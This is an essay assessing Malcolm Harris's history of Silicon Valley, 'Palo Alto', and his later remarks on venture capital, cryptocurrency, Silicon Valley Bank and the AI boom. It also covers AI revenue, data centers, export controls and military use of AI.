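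WeWork leased offices and rented out desks in them. By 2019 this business, described as "relatively tame" in a New York Review of Books essay on the company, had a supposed valuation of $47 billion. The money came largely from Masayoshi Son of the Japanese firm SoftBank, who told WeWork's co-founder, Adam Neumann, to think bigger. Harris denies that Son fell for Neumann's charm. He writes that Son had agreed to invest $60 billion of Gulf oil money and "needed places to put it". That may explain the size of Son's mistake, but he could have put the money elsewhere, and he admitted in 2019 that he had turned a blind eye to Neumann's faults.

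Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Holmes, who had dropped out of Stanford, raised $700 million. Harris calls her "a bundle of pure potential", and writes that her inexperience made her more valuable because she had no past performance to limit what investors could imagine. Of the three, she most resembles the colts of the Palo Alto System, which sold for what they might become. Yet most specialist investors in medical technology stayed away, and much of the money came from wealthy families such as the Waltons and the Murdochs. Theranos is therefore better evidence about rich people looking for high returns than about the habits of venture capitalists.

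The American Scholar's *From Black Cabs to Blacklisted* recounts that investors forced out both Kalanick, in 2017, and Neumann, and that each left with a fortune. A jury convicted Holmes of fraud in January 2022. Harris asks why two of the three founders were still billionaires if their stories were tragedies, and he predicts that "they will be back in one form or another". He was soon proved right about Neumann, when the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz put about $350 million into his new apartment-rental company in August 2022.

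"Dumb" refers to the economy as well as the people. Harris told Tumin that bankers in the early twentieth century could look at California's farmland, water, films and radio and see real growth, while recent founders have been rewarded for failing to produce anything. This contrast implies an earlier golden age, which his own book undermines. In the same interview, he says Leland Stanford's railroad partners were running a pyramid scheme.

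### Visions as sales talk

Stanford also made the kind of promise that Harris hears from founders today. He announced that his methods would make each of the country's about 13 million horses worth $100 more, for a total gain of $1.3 billion. The farm produced record-breaking trotters, but they brought no such gain to American horses in general.

Harris told Wendy Liu, in *A History of Capitalism in Palo Alto* (2023), that Leland Stanford is the prototype of technology oligarchs who "say all sorts of stuff" without knowing what they are talking about. Harris says some of it comes true because they have enough money to keep trying things until one works. Stanford had a role in the development of cinema because he paid for Eadweard Muybridge's early photographs of horses in motion, much as Steve Jobs had a role in the iPod without inventing it. Harris says the economy needs such men to invest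 large amounts of capital, and needs them to be "scammers and con men". He sees this need as clearly in Musk as in Stanford.

On this view, a founder's vision is part of the pitch. Harris told Wright that the Valley is "running out of stories to tell" and so tells less plausible ones, about colonizing Mars or building artificial general intelligence. A founder can sincerely believe the pitch and still fit the theory. The New York Review's 2023 review calls the Valley "a community of believers", and since about 90 percent of start-ups fail, it may take faith to found one. An investor looking for someone to spend $100 million would probably prefer a founder who believes in the vision.

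Musk is harder for Harris to explain than Neumann. Jacobin's *Taking a Good, Long Look Into Elon Musk and "Muskism"* (2026) calls him "a master of hype" whose claims often come to nothing, but says he has achieved a lot, including in cars and rockets. Harris would reply that engineers did the work, as Jacobin also points out. But luck is a weak explanation for two large companies in different and difficult industries. Stanford, by contrast, got rich from railroads and never did as well at anything he tried afterwards.

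Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the ideas themselves have influence. In The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* (2025), he argues that treating these men as "mere showmen" is a misreading. The title comes from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who distinguished intellectuals who lay down rules for society from those who only interpret it. Morozov argues that the founders start as interpreters, announcing what technology has made inevitable, and then demand that governments and workers conform. They can press this demand because they are very rich, have been right before, and own many of the platforms where people argue.

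The difference matters most when a forecast fails. Harris expects investors to move on to a new story. Morozov expects them to use political influence to make the old one come true, and his example is Andreessen Horowitz's prediction that cryptocurrency would replace banks. His view later gained some support in July 2025, when Donald Trump signed the first federal law governing stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Harris could point out that Uber rewrote an inconvenient law in 2020 without relying on a philosophy.

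Harris's idea that founders' talk is a sales pitch to investors doesn't explain their attacks on "wokeness" well. Morozov traces these attacks to staff revolts at Google, Microsoft and Amazon over military and deportation work. He cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, which found that the gap between liberal workers and their more right-wing bosses was wider in technology than in almost any other industry. If Morozov is right, the founders were addressing their employees, not investors. That fits the sales-pitch idea less well than it fits Harris's Marxist view that capital must control labor.

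### Crypto, a bank and the layoffs

*Palo Alto* came out in February 2023, during a bad year for the industry, and interviewers kept asking Harris to explain the news. He told Literary Hub that cryptocurrency took the logic of venture capital to its limit and was "straight up a pyramid scheme", with respected firms going "all in". One of those firms, Sequoia Capital, had just written off more than $200 million in FTX, an exchange whose founder was later convicted of fraud. Bitcoin has since reached record prices, but that doesn't settle whether Harris was right, because a pyramid scheme also looks healthy while new buyers keep arriving. Harris also told Adrian Chen, in *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, Political Awakenings, and Being Replaced by Robots* (2023), that the people who had been crypto experts two weeks earlier were now experts on AI.

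Silicon Valley Bank failed that March. Stratechery's *The End of Silicon Valley (Bank)* explains that start-ups had deposited the cash they received from investors, who gave them an unusual amount during the pandemic years. Deposits rose from $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later. The bank bought long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8 its parent company announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of them. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators took over the bank on March 10.

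Harris told Wright that the bank had "too many deposits and not enough places to put it", and that the Valley had failed in its historic role of absorbing capital. This explains why the bank had so much cash but not why it failed, since it could have bought short-term bonds and lost very little. Harris partly concedes this when he tells The Real News Network that the bank was badly run and had made a bad bet without hedging it.

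A. P. Giannini, who founded what became Bank of America, used to stop runs by piling gold where depositors could see it. Harris thought the investors of 2023 could have calmed one another in the same way, but they frightened one another in group chats and then asked Washington for help, and the government guaranteed every deposit. He noted that the same class had cooperated very well on Proposition 22, and he takes their panic as a sign that they no longer trusted the businesses their own finances depended on. It may only show that each of them would lose by being the last to withdraw, as in any bank run.

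He also predicted that the industry would be better off within six months. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, rose by more than 20 percent in that time, but venture investment in start-ups fell that year.

The third piece of news was the layoffs, which Goodman said had eliminated more than 100,000 jobs at American technology companies that year by early March, including 11,000 at Meta and 10,000 at Microsoft. Harris called the cuts "a sort of cosmetic offering to the financial markets". He said they were small compared with the hiring of previous years and were meant to show investors that companies could still dismiss thousands of people without trouble. Share prices did respond, but the cuts probably saved real money as well. Meta reported that its revenue rose 16 percent in 2023 while its costs rose about 1 percent.

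### Does the theory explain too much?

Harris explains a boom, a crash, a bank run and a recovery by the same surplus of capital, so a reader might worry that no event could count against his theory. Gary Kamiya complained of this "grand theory" in his New York Times review, objecting that Harris turns capitalism into an amoral "superintelligence" that leaves people no agency and no escape. Tim Redmond of 48 Hills answered that most of what Kamiya complained about is true, but this doesn't show that any event could count against the theory. Harris does sometimes make claims that events could have contradicted, since Neumann could have vanished and the industry could have kept sinking after March 2023.

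Harris's best reply on agency is in the book's introduction, where he writes that thinking about how capitalism uses people "is not to surrender to predetermination", because only those who understand how it uses them can begin to separate themselves from their situation. This answers Kamiya's charge that Harris allows no escape, but it is less useful to a historian who wants to know how much difference any one person made.

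The New Republic's reviewer asks what the Palo Alto System adds to a theory that already blames capitalism, and compares it with the "whipping-machine", the historian Edward Baptist's name for the violence slaveholders used to make each enslaved person pick more cotton. Harris would point to the stock farm's emphasis on potential. Slaveholders wanted cotton, whereas a buyer of promising colts, or of shares in Theranos, pays for something that does not exist yet. This distinction holds for venture capital but not for Amazon's warehouses, which the reviewer counts as part of the System, because managers there measure what workers do today.

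The Dispatches reviewer thinks Harris's sweeping account risks copying the flippant grand stories that founders tell about themselves. The New York Review's critic welcomes a history with fewer geniuses but says Harris "overcorrects", citing his claim that the economic pressures of the 1970s produced Apple's classroom computers "like a diamond". But Jobs had secured a tax credit for donating those machines to California schools, and other companies under the same pressure cut costs in other ways. The critic also asks why eugenics and other ideas should matter so much in the book if people only carry out the demands of capital.

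Harris told Liu that he tries to write neither "Great Men" history nor history from below, because his subject is the relationship between capitalists and workers. This is a persuasive defense of what the book covers, but it does not explain why Jobs responded to rising costs differently from his competitors. Harris's account of selection is a better defense because it allows for differences between founders and concerns only which of them investors will fund. With it he can explain why Kalanick rose at Uber while a more careful co-founder did not. He can also apply it to Dara Khosrowshahi, the steadier manager who replaced Kalanick and made the company profitable. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, investors who had once paid for growth began to ask for earnings.

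## What does he say about AI, and how does it compare with the boom since?

The history in *Palo Alto* ends in 2020, and the book came out in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gives background to the AI boom but does not cover it, and Harris told Olunkwa that he had not engaged with the politics of AI in the book. He made most of his comments on AI in interviews that year and appears to have said little about it since.

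His later work is mainly about other subjects. *What's Left* is about climate, and AI does not come up in his interview about it with the climate outlet Drilled. In the book, Harris argues that people will go on burning fossil fuels as long as there is money in it, and one of his examples is a group of construction workers who lobbied for gas-powered cryptocurrency mines. AI data centers raise the same problem on a larger scale. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

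### "Just capitalism"

In *Palo Alto*, Harris denies that there is an "emerging artificial superintelligence". In the epilogue, as quoted in The New Republic, he writes that what exists instead "is just capitalism, an impersonal system that acts through people". Harris is talking more about capital than computers. He is saying that people already live with a system whose goal nobody chose and nobody can change by argument. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, suggesting that executives who fear a machine with a single ruthless goal are describing their own companies.

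The line has become harder to defend as a comment on machines. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. But when Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Even so, it's no longer eccentric on the left to take the prospect of highly capable AI seriously. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, from the magazine that gave *Palo Alto* a mostly favorable review, describes AI as rapidly approaching artificial general intelligence.

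Harris also presents an unnecessary choice, because an impersonal drive to accumulate capital could produce a very capable machine.

### Software of little use

Harris told Olunkwa that people should call large language models "predictive language software". That is a fair description of the first stage of training, in which developers teach a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer, and connect it to tools so that it can act as well as write.

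Harris was much bolder about what the software is good for than about how it works. He said such programs had existed for a long time without anyone finding a particularly useful thing to do with them. He told Chen that AI was "not actually useful for any real practical economic purpose" and that its economic value might not differ much from that of cryptocurrency.

He was wrong about this. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which calculations computers can do efficiently, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Use at work is a better test of whether AI has an economic purpose. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Those are the scientists'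 own estimates, and Google helped run the study. Sales are stronger evidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. Their customers are paying for something they use, whereas most cryptocurrency buyers hoped to resell it at a higher price.

Chen had disagreed with Harris at the time. He argued that the software would do to writing what employers had long done to factory work, breaking a skilled job into parts that need less skill. He said his sister, who worked in communications, could imagine it replacing her. Harris answered with an Isaac Asimov story in which people rely on calculators for so long that mental arithmetic seems miraculous. He had talked to writers who expected writing to become a similarly rare skill, with clients paying $100 an hour for someone who could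 write a competent sentence.

Chen gave the more Marxist of the two answers. The evidence for it is still mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports on a study that found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to the study, the shortfall comes from jobs that employers never filled rather than from layoffs, and AI is only a possible cause.

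Harris could have made a better argument from his own history of hidden labor. In *How Palo Alto created capitalism as we know it* (2023), an interview for the podcast *The Gray Area*, he points out that few people ask about the immigrants who wired later Apple computers in basements around the Bay Area, though everyone remembers Steve Wozniak wiring the first one. AI has hidden workers too. In January 2023, Time reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. Karen Hao has since developed the comparison in her book *Empire of AI*. She told The Intercept (2026) that the AI companies, like empires, build their economic power on huge amounts of exploited labor.

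### A pitch to the stock market

Harris's comments on how companies sell AI have lasted better. He told Olunkwa that forgetfulness was one of California's main exports, because a company selling an unlimited future needs its customers to forget the last one. When Coca-Cola announced that it would work with OpenAI, he wondered what this had to do with "making and selling sugar water". He grouped such announcements with the layoffs of early 2023 and called them "just appeals to the stock market".

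However, a company can try to lift its share price with a product that works. Harris calls the business of Leland Stanford's railroad partners a pyramid scheme, but it did produce a working railroad. Investors may be overpaying for AI even though it is useful, as they did for railroads in the nineteenth century. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a bubble in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors early in 2026 that they would spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and their equipment. Todd's $100 billion looks small next to that, although the four companies have other customers for their computing power. Whether this is a bubble depends on how fast sales grow, which nobody knows yet.

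Harris's theory of surplus capital would predict spending on this scale. Some of the same people are also involved. The day after his second inauguration, in January 2025, Donald Trump appeared at the White House with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. One of the first investors was MGX, a fund from Abu Dhabi. Silicon Valley's relationship with the Gulf monarchies, which Harris described to 48 Hills as "very tight" in 2023, has since become closer.

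He did not expect the technology companies to own so much of the equipment. In an article that the host quotes in For The Wild's *MALCOLM HARRIS on the Globalization of Forgetfulness*, he wrote that the internet's real landlords were the property trusts that owned most data centers, while Google and Amazon were tenants. He told the host that even the largest firms liked the flexibility of renting. The companies still rent, but they have since spent enormous sums on their own sites. By September 2026 the largest AI data center in operation was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company, according to Epoch AI's ranking. The change supports Harris's larger argument, since building a data center absorbs far more capital than renting part of one.

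His judgment of Altman has also dated. He told Tumin that Altman's career was "more or less a series of catastrophes", which modern finance had turned into successes. Altman's first company, a location-sharing app called Loopt, did fail to catch on, though it sold for $43 million in 2012. But Altman went on to run Y Combinator, the best-known training program for start-ups, and then OpenAI, which has one of the fastest-growing revenues of any company in history.

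### The PayPal network in AI

Harris connects Thiel to Palantir and to the Trump administration, but in his remarks on AI he does not trace Thiel's links to Altman, OpenAI and DeepMind. These links come from the public record and fall within the period *Palo Alto* covers. Thiel provided a large part of the money for the small investment fund Altman started after selling Loopt. In 2015 Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, which set out to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020). Thiel and Reid Hoffman were among those who pledged money. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had already invested in DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

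The network's interests in AI have multiplied since. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so Thiel's Founders Fund, an early investor in SpaceX, gained an interest in Musk's AI business. The fund has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, co-founded another AI company, Inflection, and is a director of Microsoft, which hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

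Thiel has been less enthusiastic about AI than these investments suggest. In 2018 he called cryptocurrency libertarian and AI communist, arguing that AI favors central control. His hedge fund sold all its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2025, which fits David Runciman's picture of a nervous investor. *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (Gane and Burrows, 2026) connects him to AI through *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book for which he later wrote a preface. The book predicted that digital technology would free rich people from the nation-state. Gane and Burrows see AI as infrastructure for a political project of that kind.

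The network is divided on policy. As a White House adviser, David Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favored fast construction and light regulation. That October he accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Hoffman publicly defended the company. Harris's premise explains why both men have money in the business, but it doesn't explain why they disagree about what the government should do, just as it doesn't explain their different party politics.

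### Chips, models and the state

Much of federal policy since 2025 supports Harris's claim about capital and the state, which does not depend on whether AI is useful. Dispatches describes a Trump plan, as of March 2026, to achieve American "dominance" in AI, speed up data center construction and override state regulation, with some concessions on child safety and electricity prices. Herbert Hoover would have found this kind of government help for an industry familiar. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that Americans are subsidizing companies that have become too big to fail because officials treat AI adoption as a national priority.

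In 2023 Harris was more worried about China. He told Olunkwa that Americans did not understand how "belligerent" their controls on chip exports were. He thought the sanctions on Huawei were meant to keep Chinese electronics a generation behind forever, even though Chinese workers assembled much of the world's supply. He objected that Washington was treating chips made in Taiwan as American exports. He is right about the reach of the rules, which since 2022 have covered some advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

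The policy has been less consistent than Harris expected. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China for a quarter of the revenue. That sale doesn't fit a plan to hold China back forever, though a government that works closely with business might well agree to it. Despite the controls, Chinese developers trail the leading American laboratories by months rather than a generation, and they now make the best models that anyone can download.

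*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Hoover preferred this sort of voluntary cooperation. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

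The forced withdrawal does not fit the associative model well, because Anthropic's owners did not want it. Harris could reply that the state sometimes disciplines one company for the good of the rest, but he would have to show which companies gained.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with software, and it hired Google to help. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter the next year, and the company let the contract lapse. Harris told Liu in September 2023 that the protests showed "real intention from tech workers" to find out what their products were for. He compared them to the engineers and students who had investigated their own institutions during the Vietnam War, and he expected AI weapons to be a huge issue over the next decade.

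He had to wait less than three years. Palantir had taken over much of the work on Maven, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on its contract to about $1.3 billion. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

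Google's workers got the company to give up its work on Maven, but in 2018 a company co-founded by Thiel took it over. Harris explained why this happens in the *Gray Area* interview. He said that activists of the 1960s who got into a room with decision makers found they could not change those people's minds, and that even if they persuaded someone to resign, "someone else is going to come in and do the job".

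Anthropic had a similar experience in early 2026. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. Maven was reportedly running on Claude when the war began. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, the model had played in the Minab strike.

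### Executives who warn

Amodei is hard to fit into Harris's account of founders as salesmen. He sells AI, but he also asks in *The Adolescence of Technology* how humanity can survive its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. In May 2023, he, Altman and the head of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

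Harris did not foresee this, but it could be covered by a word he told For The Wild he liked, "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power as much as the advertising does. He was talking about social media companies, and his example was Facebook, which had inflated its figures for how much video people watched. Applied to AI, the term would imply that warnings of catastrophe also promote the technology. Sacks, a PayPal veteran, comes close to this argument in his complaint about Anthropic, which puts him nearly on the same side as Harris, a communist.

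The history of the warnings counts against such a cynical reading. People were issuing them long before there was anything to sell, and some of today's executives took up these fears before they had companies to promote. Thiel gave more than $1 million to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that had focused on the dangers of superintelligent machines since the 2000s.

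The executives' sincerity would matter little to Harris, because in his view an agent of capital acts out "a set of impersonal instructions" whatever he personally believes. Their later actions largely support this view. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he launched xAI that July. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web (November 2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also point out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. But Harris's view can hardly explain why Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms when doing so harmed the company.

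### Has the technology made lives better?

Steven Levy, a veteran technology writer, objects in Wired that Silicon Valley's technology has also made people's lives better. Harris argues that these benefits distract from who is harmed in producing them. In a sentence from the book that Liu quotes, he writes that capitalists owed their gains to their workers' losses, and that the "whizbang excitement" around Silicon Valley hid this. He told Tumin that Bill Gates and Steve Jobs had turned access to computers into a private privilege. He also compares California with what it might have been, asking Olunkwa why people can't take a fast train from San Francisco to Los Angeles if the state is so rich.

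This is a good question about priorities, but it doesn't answer Levy's point. Someone can benefit from a phone that badly paid workers assembled, and a scientist can save seven hours a week no matter who owns the software. Harris ends the book by urging Stanford to return its land to the Ohlone, the Indigenous people of the area. Ross Perlin raises a related objection in The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Book Marks. He writes that Harris misses the Valley's "core of curiosity and experimentation" and passes over the possibility of reclaiming Silicon Valley for the public. One might have expected a Marxist to consider that option, since it assumes that the machines are worth having.
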